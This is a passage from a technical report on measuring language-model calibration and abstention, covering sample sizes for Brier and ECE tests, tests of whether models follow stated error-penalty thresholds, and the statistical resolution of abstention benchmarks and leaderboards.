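Based on the first row, an evaluator who draws familiar and obscure items at random in equal proportions would need about 44 items in total under the Brier score, instead of 90 under the net score. The saving is much larger in the third row because the net score penalizes a guess at 0.45 only slightly, while the Brier score also penalizes claiming to be 90% sure. When the guessing model exaggerates its confidence less, as in the second row, the Brier score can need more items than the net score.

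Restricting the range of thresholds also changes the number of items needed. If the evaluator ignores thresholds below 0.5, the midpoint in the first row rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the formula gives about 10 obscure items instead of 18.

Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, calculate what an evaluator loses by seeing only a yes or no instead of the model's confidence. Their method draws a random threshold for each item and observes whether the model's confidence exceeds it, which is like letting the model answer or abstain under a randomly chosen penalty. The method gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score and adds at most 1/3 to the variance per item.

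In the running example, the comparison takes about 40 obscure items if both models face the same random threshold on each item, compared with 18 if the evaluator sees the full probabilities. On 40% of the obscure items, the threshold falls outside the range from 0.3 to 0.9, so both models behave identically and the item doesn't help distinguish them.

### Expected calibration error and its bias

The Brier score mixes calibration with knowledge, so evaluators often measure calibration separately. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and averages the gaps:

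ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Every gap counts as positive, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. In a bin of m answers from a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a, the gap averages about 0.8√(a(1 − a)/m).

With ten bins of 50 items and accuracy near 0.75, a perfectly calibrated model will have an average ECE of about 0.05. Its ECE will exceed 0.07 in about one test in 20. With 500 items per bin, the average falls to about 0.015. On the 50-item test in the running example, the calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.06, even though its stated probabilities are exactly right.

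Using more bins makes this bias worse. Splitting the same 500 items into 20 bins instead of 10 raises the average error to about 0.07. But wide bins can hide real errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 71% confidence and are right 79% of the time, while the other half have 79% confidence and are right 71% of the time. The average confidence and the share right are both 75%, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated.

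*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) corrects the upward bias by squaring the gap in each bin and subtracting an estimate of the contribution from noise, so that a perfectly calibrated model averages zero. If a model states 75% for 50 answers and gets 40 right, the squared gap is 0.0025. The noise estimate is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and the stated confidence, divided by 50², which is 0.00325. The corrected value is −0.00075, so the five-point gap is no evidence of miscalibration.

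Removing the bias doesn't remove the noise, so an evaluator still needs a significance test. Lee and colleagues recommend consistency resampling. The evaluator samples the stated probabilities with replacement, draws new outcomes as if those probabilities were correct, recalculates the error, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the model fails the test.

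A smaller ECE doesn't guarantee a better result on such a test. Lee and colleagues recalibrated older image classifiers and tested each on 8,000 images. One with an ECE of 0.62% failed, while another with 1.13% passed. A pass means only that the test found no significant error.

Researchers also use the bootstrap to put an interval around a calibration error. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 resamples in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, a study of up to 20 open-weight models. A simple bootstrap interval for ECE will almost never include zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy make the error positive in nearly every resample. Müller and colleagues collected 10,000 replies per model on each multiple-choice dataset, but from only 250 questions. With a design like this, resampling individual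 replies instead of whole questions would make the interval too narrow.

### Errors that no test can detect

No finite number of items is enough to detect every pattern of miscalibration. Lee and colleagues prove this for models whose stated confidence can take any value and whose errors can change direction over arbitrarily small ranges. For example, a model might be overconfident at 70.01%, underconfident at 70.02%, and so on. A finite test has too few answers at each level to distinguish such a pattern from luck. Even if the calibration error is 0.1, any test with a 5% false alarm rate will miss some of these patterns at least 95% of the time, which is no better than failing 5% of models at random.

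A test can detect miscalibration if accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. If there is a limit on how fast accuracy can change, the smallest calibration error a test can detect with n items shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many items. For a test that checks the probabilities of all four options on multiple-choice questions, the exponent is −2/7, and halving the detectable error takes about 11 times as many items.

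*Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) instead measures miscalibration by the distance from calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change to the stated probabilities that would make them calibrated. Suppose a model's answers at 49.9% confidence are right 60% of the time, and an equal number at 50.1% are right 40% of the time. Its calibration error is about 0.1, but changing every stated confidence to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, so its distance is only 0.001. Errors that alternate between nearby confidence levels are therefore small by this measure, and a test doesn't have to detect them.

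But those errors can matter for abstention. Under the net score, a model that answered only when its confidence was above 50% would give the second group of answers, losing an average of 0.2 points on each, and withhold the first group, which would have gained 0.2 on average. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* ECE is useful for decisions but often impossible to estimate, while the distance can be estimated but gives no guarantee about decisions. They propose checking calibration over intervals of confidence instead. In the example, checking the interval above 50% would reveal the problem, because only 40% of those answers are right.

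### What 1/ε² means in practice

Hu and colleagues show that the number of items needed to distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one at least a distance ε away is 1/ε², up to an unspecified constant factor. Their definition only requires a test to be right two-thirds of the time, a lower standard than 5% false alarms and 80% power.

A simple case shows how much the constant matters. If a model always states the same confidence, and that confidence differs from its true accuracy a by ε, the earlier formula gives 7.84 × a(1 − a)/ε² items.

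| Error to detect (ε) | 1/ε² | Items needed, accuracy 50% | Items needed, accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 196 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 784 | 282 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 19,600 | 7,056 |

The constant is about 2 at 50% accuracy and 0.7 at 90%. Testing a model that states many different probabilities can take more items, because some of those probabilities may be too high and others too low. The figures are useful for judging whether a test needs hundreds or thousands of items, but not for choosing an exact number.

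Hu and colleagues also simulated a model that was underconfident by one percentage point throughout. They tried five tolerances between 0.01 and 0.1 and recorded the smallest at which the model passed as calibrated in more than half of 100 runs. With smooth calibration error, which is closely related to the distance, this tolerance was 0.07 for 65 items, 0.03 for 257 and 0.01 for 1,025. Since the model was off by only one percentage point, most of its apparent error on a short test was noise.

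For some other measures of miscalibration, the number of items needed grows faster as ε shrinks. Hu and colleagues prove that some variants of ECE need at least about 1/ε^2.5 items. If the constant is 1, that is roughly 1,800 items at an ε of 0.05, compared with 400 for 1/ε². *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) studies a version of the distance that also accounts for which question each probability belongs to. Just to avoid overestimating this distance by more than ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ items, or 8,000 with the same ε and constant. To avoid underestimating it as well, the number of items must grow with the number of possible questions, which makes this version impractical for open-ended questions.

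Estimates of calibration error also improve more slowly as items are added when the evaluator sees only yes-or-no replies. According to Plaud and colleagues' upper bounds, halving the typical error in an ECE estimate takes about 8 times as many items with full probabilities and 32 times as many with one threshold reply per item. It is an open question whether a better method could reduce the second figure.

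### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated overall but badly calibrated on every subject. For example, it could state 70% on all questions while getting 90% right in geography and 50% in biography. At a threshold of 75%, it would decline to answer questions in both subjects, although it should answer the geography questions.

Checking ten separate subjects takes at least ten times as many items as checking one. Detecting an error of 0.05 at 50% accuracy then takes 7,840 items instead of 784. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the total to about 13,300. Subjects such as biography, recent events and questions in Māori can also overlap, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

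Multicalibration means calibration within every group in a specified collection. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that learning to make multicalibrated predictions with error ε takes about 1/ε³ examples when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for overall calibration. For an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 examples instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of groups, the rate remains 1/ε², though the constant can double with each added group.

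These results concern how much data a developer needs to produce calibrated predictions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) also studies how to check an existing model. An evaluator can estimate the error with about (d + m)/ε² examples, where m is the number of different probabilities the model states and d measures how complex the collection of groups is. However, finding the group with the largest error can take an impractical amount of computation, even with enough examples. For some collections, training a multicalibrated model is computationally easier than checking one.

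### Calibrated but useless for abstention

In the running example, a model could state 60% confidence on every item. It gets 60% right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which items to decline. It would answer every item at any threshold below 0.6 and none at any threshold above it.

This model lacks discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a model that always states the same confidence and 1 for a model that gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one.

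The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. If q is the stated confidence and r is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then

average Brier score = average of (q − r)² + variance of outcomes − variance of r

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The variance of r is the credit a model gets for separating easy items from hard ones. The variance of outcomes is 0.24 for every model in the table below, because each gets 60% of the items right.

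| Model | Confidence, familiar items | Confidence, obscure items | Miscalibration penalty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Always states its average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Always states 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident but informative | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.81 |

ECE could never distinguish the first two models, because its true value is zero for both. Comparing their Brier scores would distinguish them with about 52 items.

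*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives an interpretation of the difference. For a calibrated model, the variance of r divided by the variance of outcomes equals the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers. In the running example, the calibrated model averages 75% confidence when right and 37.5% when wrong, a gap of 0.375. Rahnev measured the same kind of gap in people.

The last model in the table is miscalibrated, but its confidence is still useful. If a threshold of 0.5 were applied directly to its stated confidence, it would answer every item. A developer could correct this by having it answer only when its stated confidence exceeds 80%, which would give exactly the calibrated model's policy.

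Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found this pattern in 15 now-old chat models. Most assigned probabilities above 95% to answers that were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models weren't better calibrated, but their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. Plaut and colleagues used only 20 questions with known answers to choose a cutoff for abstaining. Abstaining with that cutoff substantially improved scores with error penalties of 1 and 2, so finding a useful cutoff took far fewer items than measuring calibration precisely would.

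ECE can also be low because a model's confidence has become uninformative. Müller and colleagues warn that this occurs when training pushes nearly all of the model's probabilities into a narrow range that happens to match its average accuracy. They therefore publish plots of confidence against accuracy alongside ECE.

### When stated confidence doesn't drive the answers

Using stated confidence to reduce the number of items needed assumes that it reflects how the model decides what to answer. Suppose the guessing model correctly states 30% on the obscure items but answers them anyway. Its Brier score would be identical to the calibrated model's, so no number of items would separate the two by that score. A model could also abstain at the right times but say it is 90% sure whenever asked for a number, and its Brier score would then be poor even though its abstention policy is good.

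Müller and colleagues give a reason to take this objection seriously. They asked models for a probability after each answer and found that the replies clustered around a few high values. In instruction-tuned models, these probabilities did not correlate with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family on difficult questions.

The same models did have usable information about their accuracy. Müller and colleagues sampled ten replies to each prompt and found that the share that agreed was a well-calibrated measure of confidence. A poor stated probability may therefore reflect a failure to report uncertainty rather than a lack of information about it.

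In the running example, a Brier comparison takes about 44 items instead of 90, but measuring agreement between replies with ten replies per item would require 440 replies from each model. Measuring agreement saves money only when writing and grading new items costs much more than generating replies.

Plaud and colleagues test a model's confidence without asking the model to describe it. For questions with two possible replies, they use a setting in some programming interfaces to make one reply more likely by a chosen amount, then check whether the model's choice changes. This shows whether the underlying probability exceeds a threshold. But Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning often puts nearly all the probability on one option, so these probabilities can be uninformative too.

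The objection matters less when people use the probabilities directly. Someone who reads a forecast of 70% needs that number to be accurate, whatever process produced it. To test abstention, an evaluator has to record which questions the model declines as well as its stated confidence, preferably in separate runs so that asking for a number doesn't change whether the model answers.

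## Testing whether abstention follows the stated penalty

A model may abstain often, or score well under an error penalty, without adjusting to the penalty. To test whether it adjusts, an evaluator has to change the stated threshold and compare the model's responses to the same questions.

### What a score leaves open

Declining items at random can raise a score. Under the triple penalty in the running example, the guessing model scores −0.60, while the coin-tossing model, which declines half the items at random, scores −0.30.

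Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a model that came close to doing this. They first trained Granite-3.3-2B on medical exam questions with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know", then trained it further with rewards for correct answers and penalties for errors. The final model abstained on 21% of test items, and its net score was −0.01, up from −0.06 for the original model without an abstention option. But it was right on only 49% of the items it answered, compared with 47% when the original model answered everything. The test had only about 100 items, so the standard error of the 49% is nearly six points, and a modest improvement in selection could have gone undetected.

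A good score at one threshold doesn't show that a model adjusts how often it abstains when the threshold changes. Moon found that the open model OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 on 500 items at a threshold of 0.75, but it abstained on 40% of the items when the stated threshold was 0.5 and on 37% when it was 0.9.

A poor score is ambiguous too. A perfectly calibrated model that knew only 5% of the answers, and had no chance on the rest, could score at most 0.05. A score well below zero shows that the model answered too many questions, but not whether it overestimated its chances of being right or ignored the threshold.

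### Three tests

Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds the threshold. An evaluator can't observe that probability directly. But if it stays the same when the stated threshold changes, compliance has two consequences that an evaluator can check, and a third test shows whether the model chooses its answers well:

- Coverage should not rise as the threshold rises, because every item that clears 0.9 also clears 0.5.
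- The model should not answer an item at a high threshold after declining it at a lower one.
- At equal coverage, the model should decline the items it is least likely to get right.

The consistency test is stricter than the coverage test. A model could decline 50 items at a threshold of 0.5 and a different 50 at 0.9. Its coverage would be the same at both thresholds, but no fixed set of confidence levels could produce that pattern.

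If 2% of items would produce inconsistent decisions, a test of 150 items has a 95% chance of including at least one. One such item is enough to rule out compliance if the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and its beliefs are fixed. If its replies vary randomly, the evaluator also needs to know how often its decision changes when the same prompt is repeated. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 items at a threshold of 0.75, the final version of OLMo 3 7B made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the items. The main experiment avoided this problem by always taking the most likely next word.

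A low share of inconsistent items is reassuring only if the model both answers and abstains fairly often. A model that abstained at random on 70% of items at each of five thresholds would make inconsistent decisions on about 71% of them. With random abstention on only 5% of items, that share would fall to about 18%, and a model that always answered would have no inconsistent items.

### Results for 12 open checkpoints

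Moon's November 2026 study applied these tests to 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). They came from three training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave the threshold as the credit an abstention would earn. On some runs, Moon added the line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

| Result | Items | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
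| Abstention at a threshold of 0.75, without and with the line | 500 | 20% → 91% | – |
| Change in abstention from a threshold of 0.5 to 0.9, with the line | 500 | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.4 |
| Items with inconsistent decisions across five thresholds, without the line | 1,000 | 1.4% to 40.1%, depending on the checkpoint | – |
| Response to the threshold when the prompt states the chance of being right (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | 50 | 0.037 | 0.034 to 0.039 |

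Adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no scoring rule. Much of its effect therefore didn't depend on the penalty. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

Moon calculated how often the same checkpoints would abstain if they released an answer only when a calibrated estimate of its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. Abstention would rise from 54% at a threshold of 0.5 to 96% at 0.9. The actual abstention rate fell by 0.8 points.

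The flat abstention rate alone doesn't prove that the checkpoints ignored the rule. With the line in the prompt, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint declined 483 of the 500 items, and its best answers to those items were right only 32% of the time. If a model's confidence were below 0.5 on every one of those items, it would be right to decline them all at every threshold from 0.5 up.

The results without the line are harder to explain this way. Abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, with an interval of −6.3 to −4.7. The same OLMo 3 checkpoint made inconsistent decisions on 40.1% of items, about halfway between perfect consistency and the 71% expected from abstaining at random. It remains possible, as Moon acknowledges, that stating a different threshold changes the model's confidence in its answers.

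In the 50-item experiment, Moon tried to separate the use of a threshold from the ability to estimate confidence. Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The checkpoints still barely responded to the threshold. Fifty items gave a narrow interval because Moon tested each one at seven stated probabilities and several thresholds, and recorded the probability of each choice instead of just the choice. But the interval doesn't cover other wordings. The average response was 0.182 when the prompt contained no real question.

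### Detecting a change of less than one point

Moon could detect a change of 0.8 points because every checkpoint saw the same 500 items at each threshold and made the same decision on most of them both times. If a share d of decisions changes and the net change is δ, the variance is only d − δ², and the earlier sample-size formula becomes

n = 7.84 × (d − δ²)/δ²

The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.2 points. Testing 12 checkpoints on 500 items gives 6,000 pairs, and with that many we would expect a standard error of this size if about 2.4% of decisions changed independently. Detecting a net change of 0.8 points would then take about 2,900 pairs. Detecting the same change with different items at each threshold would take about 17,000 replies per threshold.

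A test of a single checkpoint with 500 items could reliably detect only a change of about 1.9 points or more. The average also combines checkpoints whose individual changes ranged from −5.8 to +2.4 points. Because the four models share some of their training data and methods, the interval doesn't apply to other open models.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Larger models have responded more clearly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to a four-option format. It first recorded each model's confidence with no option to abstain, then repeated the questions with instructions to abstain below a stated confidence, using 11 thresholds from 0% to 100%. This gave 11,000 decisions per model, but from only 1,000 questions.

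GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose and less as its earlier confidence rose, and the two effects were about equally strong. Question difficulty added almost nothing once the analysis included confidence.

The researchers also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is better evidence that confidence affects abstention than a correlation between the two.

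However, GPT-4o did not apply the threshold accurately. According to the fitted model, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was about 46%. At the same confidence and a threshold of 70%, it would abstain about two times in three, although the instructions required an answer.

GPT-4o was also only moderately good at choosing which questions to decline. In an earlier stage, with an abstention option but no stated threshold, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. If its answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. The gap of nearly ten points between its accuracy on the questions it answered and on those it declined is about three times the standard error, so the abstentions weren't random, but many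 were on questions it would have answered correctly.

Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The experiment therefore shows that some models can use confidence to follow a threshold, but not that models usually do so with whatever wording an evaluator chooses.

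This makes the conflict with Moon's results smaller than it first appears. The experiment used larger models and explicitly told them to choose an answer, estimate its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon's prompts stated the rule but gave no procedure. Size alone didn't guarantee a response, though, since abstention hardly changed with the threshold in the two 32-billion-parameter models Moon tested.

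### How frontier models respond

Kalai and colleagues' February 2026 tests allow a rough check on four frontier models, though their developers have since released newer ones. If a model's replies don't change with the penalty, each point added to the penalty lowers its score by the share of items it gets wrong. A smaller drop per point at higher penalties means the replies changed.

| Model | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 | Score, penalty of 9 | Fall per point, from 1 to 3 | Fall per point, from 3 to 9 |
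|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

GPT-5 clearly changed its replies. Gemini's scores are close to what a fixed set of replies would earn if 70% were right and about 25% wrong. Its replies may still have changed, because a fall in correct answers could offset a fall in errors. An evaluator would need its decisions on individual items to tell whether they did.

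*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports a weaker response over a wider range of penalties. Abstention on Humanity's Last Exam stayed largely flat as the stated penalty rose from 0 to 100, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0 to 0.99. Yet using the models' stated confidence afterwards to decide which answers to keep would have avoided large losses at high penalties.

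### Comparing selection at equal coverage

An evaluator compares selection at equal coverage because a score depends on both. Terven and colleagues give a formula that, on the scale used here, becomes

score = coverage × (accuracy on answered items − t)/(1 − t)

If two methods answer the same number of items at the same threshold, any difference between their scores must come from their accuracy on those items.

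The simplest comparison is with declining at random. The evaluator makes the model answer every item in a separate run, then checks whether its answers are right more often on the items it had chosen to answer than on those it had declined. If there are A answered items and D declined ones, with accuracies a and d, the standard error of the gap is

√[a(1 − a)/A + d(1 − d)/D]

The smaller group contributes most of this sum. The table shows the smallest gap a test would detect with 80% power if accuracy is near 60% in both groups.

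| Items in the test | Answered | Declined | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 980 | 20 | 31 points |
| 10,000 | 9,980 | 20 | 31 points |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 43 points |

Adding 9,000 answered items to a test with only 20 abstentions hardly makes the result more reliable. The same is true of adding abstentions when a model answers only 20 items. Moon's minimum of 20 answers and 20 abstentions is therefore enough to calculate a result for one checkpoint, but usually not enough to trust it.

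The running example needs far fewer items because the gap between 90% and 30% is so large. An exact test with 12 items of each has 83% power. If the figures were 70% and 60%, the test would need about 350 of each.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate content, reports error rates for models that answer only the half of the items on which they are most confident. The error rate was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.6% on a random half, and 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 32.2%. By the formula above, about 100 items would be enough to detect the first improvement and about 300 the second. Choosing the most confident half within each source benchmark gave Qwen2.5-32B nearly the same error rate, 4.9%, so the improvement didn't come merely from avoiding the harder benchmarks.

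It is harder to show that one good way of selecting items is better than another. Both methods will answer many of the same items, and those cancel out. Suppose each method answers x items that the other declines, with accuracies p and q on them. The comparison then needs

x = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, x is about 290. If the two methods differ on only 5% of items in each direction, the benchmark needs about 5,800 items.

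Moon's comparison at equal coverage shows the difficulty. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the checkpoints answered an average of 37 of the 500 items. Their best answers to those items were right 85% of the time, well above the 47% expected from random selection. Moon compared this with P(True), a confidence measure equal to the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. Accuracy was 89% on the same number of items with the highest P(True). The gap was 3.8 points, with an interval from −4.7 to 10.8.

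Given that interval, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more, and even perfect selection would have produced a gap of just 15. Detecting a gap of 3.8 points would take roughly 4,200 items at the same coverage, even when averaging over all 12 checkpoints. For the final OLMo 3 checkpoint alone, the interval ran from −43 to +33 points.

More items would not resolve every disagreement about selection. Without the line, the share of correct answers among the items the checkpoints declined was 6.8 percentage points higher than P(True) would have produced. The gap fell to 1.3 points when Moon kept only items whose answer stayed the same between prompts, and rose to 14.8 points when Moon scored the answers each model gave under the rule.

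### Applying the threshold outside the model

Developers can filter the model's answers instead of relying on it to follow the rule. Terven and colleagues did this, releasing only answers whose estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. This kind of filter passes the coverage and consistency tests automatically, because raising the threshold can only remove answers. Whether it improves the score depends on how good the estimates are.

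Moon tried this with P(True), recalibrated using the correct answers to other items in the same test. At a threshold of 0.5, the recalibrated P(True) scored 0.134 points per item higher than the checkpoints' own decisions with the "I abstain" line. At 0.75, the difference was only 0.016 points, and its interval included zero.

Recalibration requires graded answers too. In a separate experiment with the final OLMo 3 checkpoint at a threshold of 0.75, the external threshold scored −0.042 when Moon calibrated it on 100 graded answers, 0.023 with 200, and 0.036 with 2,540. The graded questions also have to resemble those on which developers will use the threshold. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the method released too many wrong answers and scored below a policy of never answering.

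Training the model to follow thresholds has had mixed results. Moon trained the final OLMo 3 checkpoint on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of items at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, so it failed the coverage test. A version trained on four thresholds answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and its decisions were inconsistent on only 0.1% of items. But at 0.75 it scored no better than a model that never answers, and adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of the items.

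## What current abstention benchmarks can resolve

The main abstention benchmarks have between 1,000 and 6,000 items. That is enough to separate models whose net scores differ by several points per hundred items, but the leading models' scores are often closer than that. Wrong answer keys, biased grading and leaked questions also cause errors that adding items doesn't remove.

### Benchmarks in use in late 2026

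OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions written by people. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that it had wrong labels, redundant questions and too many questions on some topics. They removed duplicates, balanced the topics and reconciled conflicting sources, which left the 1,000 questions of *SimpleQA Verified*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 score when the new benchmark was released, at 55.6 out of 100.

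F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all items a model gets right and the share of answered items it gets right. If c is the first share and v is the model's coverage, then F1 = 2c/(1 + v). Answering one more item raises F1 if the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model with an F1 of 0.556 should answer whenever it is more than 28% sure. In the running example, the calibrated model gets 45% of all items right at 50% coverage, and the guessing model gets 60% right at full coverage. Both have an F1 of 0.60, so no number of items would separate them by F1.

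*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The agent revised or dropped ambiguous questions, and the final selection favoured questions that were hard for frontier models. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but doesn't state a penalty.

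The main score is the Omniscience Index:

100 × (correct − incorrect)/(correct + partly correct + incorrect + abstained)

This is the net score multiplied by 100, with partly correct answers treated as abstentions. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from a half to a third.

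Artificial Analysis kept the full penalty when it released version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had previously published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

The company's overall Intelligence Index combines these results differently, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all items the model didn't get right. The two components can conflict. Suppose a model gets 68% of items right, gets 22% wrong and declines the rest. If it correctly answers another 1% of items instead of declining them, its higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 69% to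 71%, because it makes the same number of errors among fewer items that it didn't get right, and this subtracts 0.11 points.

Other recent benchmarks differ in where their questions come from:

- FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), has 2,104 questions on subjects that interest users, with answers in Wikipedia. Its builders chose questions that a set of open models found hard, which could put those models at a disadvantage in later comparisons.
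- *Know2Guess* (2026) has 1,200 items in five domains. A program constructed 240 of them to have no supported answer, so abstaining is the right response to those.
- HLE-Diamond is a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam. Its prompt asks for a confidence score, but Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy.

### The smallest differences they can detect

Suppose two models' scores differ by one point on the 30% of items where one answers and the other abstains, and are the same on the rest. The variance of the difference is then about 0.30 per item. The table gives the smallest gap in net score that would be significant at the 5% level, and the larger true gap that a test would detect with 80% power.

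| Test | Items | Just significant | Detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small in-house test | 200 | 0.076 | 0.108 |
| SimpleQA Verified or HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Know2Guess | 1,200 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| FACTS Parametric | 2,104 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | 6,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

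These figures assume that an evaluator computes a net score from each model's replies, even where the benchmark reports something else.

Results for one domain are much less precise. If Artificial Analysis had divided its questions evenly, the same assumptions would give the following limits.

| Part of AA-Omniscience | Items | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, original version | 1,000 | 0.048 |
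| One domain, version 1.1 | 500 | 0.069 |
| One domain, original public questions only | 100 | 0.153 |
| One of the 42 topics, version 1.1 | 71 | 0.18 |

Jackson and colleagues likewise warn against relying on domain results from the 600 public questions.

Both tables understate the limits for models that rarely abstain. When one model is right and the other is wrong, their scores differ by two points, which contributes four times as much to the variance as a one-point difference. If the models differ by one point on 15% of items and by two points on another 15%, every limit is about 1.6 times the value shown.

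A shorter benchmark can be as powerful as the full one if it leaves out only questions that every model answered correctly. Suppose two models differ on 1,800 of 6,000 questions, and a 3,000-question version keeps all 1,800. The gap between their scores and the standard error of that gap both double, so the shorter test is equally likely to detect the difference.

### Which leaderboard gaps exceed chance

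In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original version of *AA-Omniscience* with 44 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 and another setting of GPT-6 Astra, both with 43. A one-point gap is below the 1.4 points needed for significance, so the results don't show which model was better.

The company tests each model only once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by reporting that ten repeated runs of several models had standard deviations below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, where it equals half an index point, because changing one of the 6,000 answers moves the index by more than 0.005. But repeated runs measure only how much a model's answers vary on the same questions. The choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for a model with 67% right and 24% wrong, like Claude Fable 5.1.

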